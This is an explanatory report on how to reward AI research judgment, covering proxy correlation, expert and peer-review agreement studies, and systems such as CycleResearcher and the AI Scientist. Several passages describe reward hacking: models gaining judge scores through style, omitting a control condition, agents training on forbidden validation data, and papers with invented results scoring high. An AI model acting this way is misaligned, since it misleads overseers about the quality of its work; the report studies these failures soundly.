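# Training Signal for Research Judgment and Scientific Taste

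## What is research judgment, and why is it hard to reward?

Research judgment is skill at choosing research ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results. Scientific taste is the part of judgment that concerns which ideas are worth pursuing. Execution is a separate skill that covers writing the code, running the experiment and collecting the numbers. Training an AI system in any of these usually involves reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the score for each attempt determines how the model changes. Execution is often easy to score because code either passes its tests or fails them, but judgment usually has no known correct answers to score against.

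Researchers define taste differently, so a model can do well under one definition and badly under another. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses "research taste" more broadly to cover problem choice, experimental design and the interpretation of results, which together make up research judgment.

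The gap between execution and judgment began to matter in practice in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, but still called humans central to the work.

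### Four things a reward could score

In a small invented study, a language model gets 30% of school word problems wrong. A researcher suspects that the model misreads the questions, and that telling it to restate each question before answering will cut the errors.

The design uses 1,000 problems and three conditions. The model answers directly, restates the question first, or first writes an unrelated passage as long as the restatement. Choosing the last condition took most of the judgment, because any extra text might help for reasons unrelated to reading.

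Out of a thousand problems, the model gets 300 wrong when it answers plainly, 240 when it restates the problem, and 250 when it writes the unrelated passage. The better interpretation is that extra text helps. It would be careless to conclude that restating itself works, because restating led to only ten fewer errors than the unrelated passage, a difference well within chance.

Concluding that restating the question improves reasoning in language models would be overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports. The study covered one model and one type of problem, and the unrelated passage did nearly as well as the restated question.

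A study's idea, design, interpretation and claim can each be good while the others are bad. Here the idea turned out mostly wrong, but the study was still good. A reward for ideas that "work" would have penalised the researcher for including the condition that exposed the mistake. The four also become available for scoring at different times. Someone has to decide on an idea when it is only text, whereas a claim comes with data that a reader can check.

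### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by drawing one word fragment after another from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt produces different outputs on different tries. To train the model with a reward, the trainer samples several outputs and gives each a number, called the reward signal, which doesn't record why the output scored well. An update then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the fragments in high-scoring outputs more probable. This process repeats for many thousands of rounds, gradually changing how the model writes.

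Tong and colleagues use a version named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing. To keep changes to the model small, GRPO clips how much a single update can gain by altering an output's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

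The score for the mathematics problem comes from comparing the final answer with the known one, so a wrong answer gets 0 however well it is argued. Some research work can be scored in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which Claude models receive code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

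Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests part of research judgment. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, a separate coding agent runs them, and a score on held-out test data measures the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached expert-level scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, measured in computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is evidence about how well models design and interpret experiments. It is little evidence about whether a model can find a problem worth solving, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and built the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback.

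No held-out data could show whether the restating study was worth a week of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes the same point about AI safety research, much of which involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet. It falls back on human judgment as the ground truth.

Human judgment is slow, so developers usually replace it with a reward model, which they train to predict the judgment and then use to reward another model. The training data often consists of pairwise comparisons, which record which of two items is better but give no absolute score. Tong and colleagues argue that comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one alone. They trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used it to run a round-robin tournament within each GRPO group. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group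 of eight ideas requires 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven earns a reward of 0.71.

Every win in the tournament is another idea's loss, so the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the ideas are good or bad. The reward curve therefore cannot show that the ideas are getting better, and showing this requires evidence from outside the tournament.

### Five tests for a reward signal

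Nobody can measure research quality directly, so people use proxies, which are measurable quantities such as citation counts, reviewers' scores and reward model ratings. To decide whether a proxy is fit to train on, it helps to ask whether it tracks quality, how noisy it is, how long it takes to become available, what it costs, and whether it still tracks quality once a model is optimised for it.

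It is hard to show that a proxy tracks research judgment, because it can only be compared with another proxy. Zhong and colleagues scored models by how closely their proposals, written from literature frozen at the end of 2025, matched what the same fields published in 2026. On ideas, the models reached about 18% of the level at which human papers match one another. This score could penalize originality, since a proposal that resembles no published paper may be an opportunity that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review proposals in a blinded review, and the unmatched ones fared worst. This makes the score a more credible proxy, to the extent that the experts can be trusted.

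Noise is disagreement between judgments of the same item, such as two reviewers' scores for one proposal. Bias is an error in the same direction that all the judgments share. Averaging more judgments reduces noise but does not reduce bias.

Late rewards are a problem because a training update can't be made until the reward arrives. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures don't rank models against people, because the human was known to have erred at every one of these moments. This kind of judgment depends on hindsight, so it has to wait until the session ends. A reward based on citations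 would be delayed by years.

A modest training run might have 1,000 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, which comes to 512,000 outputs to score. If each score required a full run of the kind that Jaffe and Sherburn allow, 40 hours on one high-end processor, scoring would take about 20 million processor-hours. That is why stand-ins that need less compute, such as reward models, are so tempting.

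Whether a signal still tracks quality when a model is trained to maximise it is the hardest of the five to test in advance. Evidence that a proxy tracks quality nearly always comes from work that wasn't written to score well on it, but training produces work optimised to do so.

### What selection on a proxy buys

We can calculate how useful a weak proxy is before anyone trains on it. Suppose quality and proxy scores both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with correlation r, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, an idea with a proxy score of p has an expected quality of r × p.

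If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 100 randomly drawn ideas will score on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of that idea is r × 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between proxy score and quality.

| Correlation r | Expected quality of the best of 100 | Random pairs that the proxy orders correctly |
|---|---|---|
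| 1 | 2.51 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 67% |
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 55% |

An idea 1.25 standard deviations above average would beat about 89% of the pool, and one 0.38 above would beat about 65%, so even a poor proxy does better than picking at random. However, it also overrates the ideas it selects. At r = 0.15, the chosen idea scores 2.51 standard deviations above average on the proxy, but its expected quality is only 0.38 above average.

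The last column converts each correlation r into the kind of accuracy that studies of pairwise comparison report, using a standard formula for bell curves, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The formula holds for random pairs. Researchers often keep only pairs with a clear gap between the two items, as Tong and colleagues did with citations, and the same judge will be more accurate on those pairs than on two ideas picked at random.

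Generating more ideas helps little. The top-scoring idea of 1,000 is expected to score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, compared with 2.51 for the top of 100. If the proxy's correlation with quality is r = 0.15, this raises the chosen idea's expected quality from 0.38 to 0.49. Raising r to 0.20 with only 100 ideas achieves slightly more. If the proxy's errors are pure noise, averaging four independent readings instead of using one raises r from 0.5 to 0.76, and the top-scoring idea of 100 then has an expected quality of 1.90.

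### When style is cheaper than quality

All of this assumes a fixed pool of ideas. Training changes the pool, and that is where a respectable correlation can mislead.

Suppose a proxy measures quality plus style, where style is whatever pleases the judge without making the research better, such as confident wording, a catchy name for the method, or a tidy story. If quality and style vary equally and independently across existing papers, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.71, which most people would consider good. Out of 100 existing papers, the one with the highest proxy score has an expected quality 1.77 standard deviations above average. Its expected style is equally far above average, which does no harm.

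When the proxy is used as the reward in GRPO training, the eight outputs in a group come from one model answering one prompt, so they probably differ little in quality but can differ a lot in tone. If quality varies only a fifth as much as style within a group, the proxy's correlation with quality in that group is 0.20. The update then depends mostly on style, even though the proxy looked sound across the literature.

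The result also depends on how hard each trait is to change. Suppose average quality rises by a and average style by b, and training maximizes a + b minus a penalty for moving the model away from where it started. If the penalty is 5a² + 0.25b², a change in quality is penalized twenty times as heavily as an equal change in style. The best trade-off is then a = 0.1 and b = 2, so the score rises by 2.1 but quality accounts for only 0.1 of that. Style may eventually reach a limit, after which differences in quality would count for more, but only if the model hasn't learned some new way to raise the judge's score in the meantime.

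Quality can also fall. In the restating study, the easiest way to make the write-up more impressive is to leave out the unrelated-passage condition. The result then looks clean, with one simple instruction removing a fifth of all errors, and a judge that reads only the abstract cannot tell that a condition is missing.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It happens even on tasks whose results can be checked. Jaffe and Sherburn used an agent to audit the submissions in their benchmark and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbade. They could discard those submissions because they broke a written rule, but an auditor has no such rule to apply to a proposal that has only become more persuasive.

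## Do experts agree on which research ideas are good?

The most direct way to reward scientific taste would be to have experienced researchers read proposals and pick the best ones. A model trained on their choices would learn both the judgment they share and their individual quirks. Having several researchers rate the same proposals independently gives a rough estimate of how much the ratings reflect each.

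Baig and colleagues built TASTE, which scores a model by how often it picks the AI safety proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Language models did most of the selection, which cut 80 candidates per question to three, leaving 135 proposals for 45 questions.

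Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them covered each question. Each first scored alone and recorded weak, medium or strong confidence, then discussed disagreements with one of the other three and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other discussion pair, who had not taken part in that rater's conversation. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

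| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise from 53% to 68% compares all solo judgments with strongly confident judgments after discussion. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on roughly 60 to 75 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. Raters may also have learned from the discussion which of their opinions were shaky and lowered their stated confidence in those. The lower confidence ratings would still help anyone collecting labels decide which ones to discard. Averaging the solo scores of two discussion partners did not improve agreement, which stayed at 57%.

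### How solid is the 77%?

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one rater was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

For many of these pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate of agreement often uses scores from two different people. Suppose the labelling rater gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. Baig and colleagues randomly drew one outside score for each proposal and counted an agreement if A's was higher. They left out ties. On the 85 pairs that gave a result, outside scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

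Some people score more harshly than others, so comparing scores from different raters probably understates agreement a little. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both proposals. Other checks gave lower figures. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs the cap removes, and it falls to about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels.

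The 77% agreement rate covers only comparisons where one expert saw a wide gap between the proposals and felt sure of it. With four raters and three possible pairs per question, the raters made about 540 judgments between proposals for the same question, and only 19 passed this filter. For an ordinary pair, a rate near 50% is a better guess.

### How models did on the same pairs

Of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, the worst scored 41%, and the average was 52%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models were guessing independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%.

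Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

Models had trouble with those 18 partly because they gave the question too much weight. The raters and the models had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' written justifications relied on it for 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the same-question pairs.

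Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

Models also weighed the proposals differently from the researchers. When five models rated which proposal in a pair was more important, their ratings correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) and weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices and hardly at all with the models' own. The models could apparently rate a quality that the researchers favoured but didn't use it when choosing, which training might fix fairly easily.

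### Rating ideas before and after the work

Experts in natural language processing agreed little more about research ideas than experts did about safety proposals, which may be unusually hard to judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing experts to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and experts in a small test could not tell the human ideas from the agent's.

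In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The language model's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty, averaging 5.64 against 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores, 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were not significantly different. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best, since most writers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, ranked it around the top 43% of their past ideas.

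Individual reviewers agreed poorly. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with the sorting 56% of the time. The equivalent figures were 66% and 72% at two machine-learning conferences where reviewers could see results. Averaging more than 100 reviews per group still showed the difference in novelty between groups, but couldn't establish whether the reviewers were right. One warning sign is that overall scores correlated 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility.

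For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the language model and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could adjust experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

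| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ones on all four measures, although with 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that the model's scores dropped more, since they fell significantly further than the human scores on every measure.

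Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 model ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness before the work began, while the pool they came from averaged about 5.5, so perhaps half a point of the 1.88-point drop was regression to the mean. Changes made during the work explain little. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned evaluation by human judges because it would have cost too much, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those ideas.

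Judging by the reviewers' comments, a simpler reason may be that they often assumed the method would succeed when they scored the idea before the work was done. Afterwards, they could see that the method barely beat a simple baseline, or that the experiments left out an obvious comparison.

Scores for unexecuted ideas were therefore biased as well as noisy, and the bias favoured the language model. Si and colleagues also found that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and moderately negatively correlated for excitement about the model's ideas. Rewarding that model for ideas that excited reviewers could have made its projects worse. Twenty-four ideas from a 2024 model are weak evidence of how newer systems would do, but the reviewers' tendency to assume an idea will work doesn't depend on the model.

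### Grant reviewers disagree too

Funders have collected expert ratings of proposed research for decades. Studies of these ratings often report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. At the lower values, differences between reviewers explained more of the variation than differences between applications did.

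Reviewers may agree least about the strongest applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this difference comes from where the funding line falls, because reviewers' scores were actually further apart for the poorer applications. Still, funders have to choose between applications near that line, and a reward meant to pick out the best ideas would have to distinguish between similarly close candidates.

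Choosing reviewers more carefully may not increase agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether factors such as expertise, experience and research area were related to agreement. Several were, but most effects were small.

As a counterexample, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts assessing proposals for a large European Union fellowship scheme, even before they met to reach a consensus. The analysis suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If so, the result is less encouraging than it looks, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely even if they can't tell which proposal is better.

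### Mistakes, forecasts and taste

*Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of grant reviewers, argues that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise. A reward needs to separate this kind of disagreement from error, and the discussions recorded for TASTE give some idea of how common each is. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

About a third of the disagreements came from mistakes or gaps in knowledge: a rater had misread the proposal (17%), a rater didn't know about earlier work (9%), or both raters found the text confusing (6%). Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Those disagreements have a right answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find it. In 21% of cases, the raters put different weight on importance, tractability and novelty, which is closest to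 what people usually mean by taste. Most of the rest were miscellaneous.

Averaging experts' scores reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it also hides differences in taste. An idea that two experts score 5 and two score 1 gets the same average as an idea that all four score 3. One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each researcher.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 ideas and trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings. On ideas held back from training, the first researcher's model ordered 77% of pairs the way that researcher had, and the second researcher's model did so for 75%. When the models were tested against the second researcher's ratings, that researcher's own model scored 80% and the first researcher's model scored 75%. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both people. Models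 trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered pairs the way the two researchers had 54% and 46% of the time, but they also received a literature review as input, so the comparison isn't exact.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator with GRPO. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older and larger model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Neither result is clearly better than chance. It is still unknown whether each researcher would prefer their own generator to the one trained for the other, because Gu and colleagues ran that comparison only with language-model raters.

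A taste model also made a poor reward by itself. The full reward subtracted penalties for faults such as unsupported claims and infeasible plans. Gu and colleagues trained a generator without these penalties on the taste of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their language-model raters. Terra preferred the version trained with the full reward in 69 of 76 comparisons.

*TIGER* needed thousands of ratings from each person. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the tastes of seven quantum-algorithm researchers from 15 comparisons each. They trained a shared preference model on the judgments of language models that could see how the research turned out, then adjusted it for each person. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so their tastes did differ, but adjusting for individual taste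 improved the average score only slightly. On a strict measure that requires the model to choose correctly whichever order a pair is shown in, the shared model scored 0.680 and the personal versions scored 0.693. With ten test comparisons per researcher, that is a difference of about one comparison out of 70.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-chance agreement in TASTE. The most likely explanation is that the ideas in *TIGER* varied more. They came from five models of very different strength, and two raters who can both recognize a weak model's output will often agree. The TASTE proposals all came from one model, after heavy selection. A GRPO group seems much more like TASTE, because it contains several ideas from one model answering one prompt. Expert labels may therefore be least reliable on the comparisons that training depends on.

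### What expert labels cost

In their first study, Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, and each review took about 32 minutes. At that rate, scoring the 512,000 outputs from the modest training run described earlier would cost $12.8 million and take about 270,000 hours of expert time. Scoring completed projects would be prohibitively expensive, at about $1.5 billion for the same number of outputs. Each project in the second study cost roughly $2,700 in pay, plus computing and about four reviews at $50 each.

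Training a reward model takes far less expert time. Raters in TASTE spent about six minutes on each proposal when working alone, so 2,000 ratings like those Gu and colleagues collected would take about 200 hours. Labels that other experts agree with take longer. Including discussion, the TASTE raters spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair.

A simple model shows how much that extra effort might help. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% implies that q is 0.62, while 68% implies 0.80. For a majority vote to get about 90% of pairs right, it would take 25 experts if q is 0.62 and three if q is 0.80. The 53% is itself uncertain, and if the true figure were 50%, adding more votes would not help. Voting also would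 not settle disagreements about what matters, because they have no right answer.

A reward model also needs new labels as training moves the generator away from the ideas that experts first rated. Gu and colleagues collected none during training. If experts reviewed 1% of the outputs in the modest run, they would review 5,120 ideas. At $25 a review, three reviews of each idea would cost $384,000, and 25 reviews of each would cost $3.2 million. The lower figure assumes judgments as reliable as the strongly confident ones in TASTE, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

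## What happens when peer review scores become the reward?

Conferences collect far more expert judgments than any study of research ideas has. Their volunteer reviewers score finished papers, so they can see how the work turned out. A trainer can use these scores as a reward without paying for new labels.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers whether a paper is sound, clear, original and significant, and then asks for an overall score from 1 to 10. Each reviewer decides how to weigh novelty against rigour in that score. The score is also partly a judgment of whether the paper belongs at this particular conference, because much of the scale refers to the conference's own standard. A 6 means the paper is slightly above the bar for acceptance, and a 10 puts it among the top 5% of accepted papers. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper, and they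 may change their scores after reading the authors' reply and discussing the paper. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, then recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) analysed 134,912 of these reviews, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Si and colleagues paid $50 for each review of a finished project. At that rate, the reviews Huang analysed would cost about $6.7 million.

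The scores need some preparation before training. For *ReviewRL*, a system that learns to write reviews, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) averaged each paper's scores and converted them to a common scale. Many averages fell between 5 and 6, so a model could do quite well by giving every paper a middling score. To discourage this, they dropped some of the papers with middling scores and repeated the ones with extreme scores.

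### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two independent committees, an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated it with more papers and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed. They published the results as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

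| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The overall disagreement looks modest because both committees rejected most papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it rests on fewer than 90 acceptances. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who had scored them higher, which may have slightly exaggerated the disagreement.

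Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline, and in another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked papers they had written together, so careless reviewing can't explain all of the disagreement.

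The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is partly because these choices also depend on how many people might be interested in a paper. Still, training on review scores pushes a model towards the top of the scale, where a second committee is least likely to confirm the score.

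Across all papers, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59 in 2021. The formula for random pairs given earlier implies that the committees would put two papers in the same order about 70% of the time. That is clearly better than the 53% for safety proposals in TASTE, although a random pair of submissions is often easier to order because one paper is obviously weaker.

ICLR has run no such experiments, but Huang estimated the disagreement by simulating second committees from the published scores. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. The true figures may be higher, since the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the actual rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

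### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the submissions. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

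The low correlation between accepted papers' review scores and their citations does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. These papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a flawed measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. If so, a reward based on review scores would be most useful early in training, while a model still writes obviously bad papers.

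Reviewers' confidence in their reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than review scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, because it makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. A writer model could learn to write more clearly without doing better research.

### Training a writer on simulated reviews

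In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a reward built from review scores. They first fine-tuned a language model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR papers to serve as the judge. It writes several reviews of a paper, each with a score, and averages the scores.

CycleReviewer's predictions of the average score from a paper's other reviewers were off by 0.92 points on average, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. It could do this without understanding the papers better, because a human's score includes a personal opinion that the other reviewers don't share, whereas a model trained on thousands of reviews can learn to predict the typical opinion. CycleReviewer correctly predicted whether the conference accepted a paper 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a single human reviewer.

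CycleResearcher, the writer, first learned to imitate about 12,700 accepted papers. It then received lists of references with their abstracts and wrote three complete papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers formed a training pair. An update then raised the writer's probability of producing the higher-scoring paper relative to the lower-scoring one. Weng and colleagues sampled new papers from the updated writer and repeated the process.

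To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer invent the experimental results in all of these papers, so the reward could depend on whether a result looked plausible but not on whether it was true.

After training, the smallest version of the writer averaged 5.36 from CycleReviewer, compared with 5.12 without reinforcement learning. Human-written preprints averaged 5.24 and accepted conference papers 5.69. But CycleReviewer supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't show whether the writer learned to produce better papers or only learned what CycleReviewer scores highly.

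Weng and colleagues also had three experts in natural language processing score papers using the ICLR guidelines. They generated 100 papers with CycleResearcher and gave the experts the ones CycleReviewer scored highest. For comparison, the experts also scored papers from the AI Scientist, an earlier system that runs its own experiments.

| Papers | Average from CycleReviewer | Average from human reviewers |
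|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.44 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

The selected papers scored well above accepted conference papers with CycleReviewer but well below them with human reviewers. The comparison is rough because the figures in a row may describe different sets of papers, and the human scores for accepted papers came from ICLR's own reviewers, who may have been more generous than the three experts. Even so, the gap is large and in the direction expected from heavy selection on an imperfect proxy.

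The experts preferred CycleResearcher to the AI Scientist. However, they never scored papers from CycleResearcher before reinforcement learning, so there is no human evidence that training on the reward improved anything. They also rated CycleResearcher's papers, whose experiments were invented, higher for soundness than the AI Scientist's, with an average of 2.6 against 2.2 on a four-point scale.

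### When human reviewers read AI-written papers

Independent reviewers provide a better test because the writer hasn't trained on their scores. The best-known case is *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), which succeeds the AI Scientist and writes its own code from scratch. With the organisers' permission, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on ideas that had failed. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

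One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The paper reported that a penalty on large changes between successive steps did not help a neural network generalise. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other networks and tasks.

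Yamada and colleagues then inspected the code and found different problems. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the test results unreliable. The reviewer concerns they report don't include this overlap. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty acted on. One published review, which gave the paper a 7 and stated high confidence, describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, but the code applied it to the input embeddings.

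Acceptance at this workshop is a low bar. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the later journal account of the project, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Three submissions with that 70% chance would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues also found underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations across the system's papers.

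There may have been earlier acceptances. R&D World (2025) reports the company Autoscience's claim that its agent Carl already had papers accepted, but does not independently confirm it.

The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 was a larger trial and required AI systems to be the main authors. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), it received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language-model reviewers scored the other 253, and a human expert also assessed each of the top 79. The committee accepted 48. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts only five of the 48 as fully AI-generated.

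These acceptances are weaker evidence than the workshop's, because no human expert assessed the 174 complete papers that the language models ranked lower. The models also worked from sample ICLR reviews, as *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes, so they were not independent of conference habits.

### What the reviewers didn't see

The overlapping data went unmentioned partly because reviewing a paper doesn't normally involve auditing its code. The 2021 NeurIPS review form asks for a summary, an assessment, comments on limitations and ethics, a score and a level of confidence. It has no field for whether the reviewer ran the code or looked at the raw data. Reviewers who rate their confidence 3 out of 5 ("fairly confident") also state that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

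A reward built on reviewers' scores would discourage mistakes that reviewers can catch in the text, such as a faulty proof or a missing comparison. It would do little to discourage code that doesn't match the paper's description or reported numbers that didn't come from the experiment.

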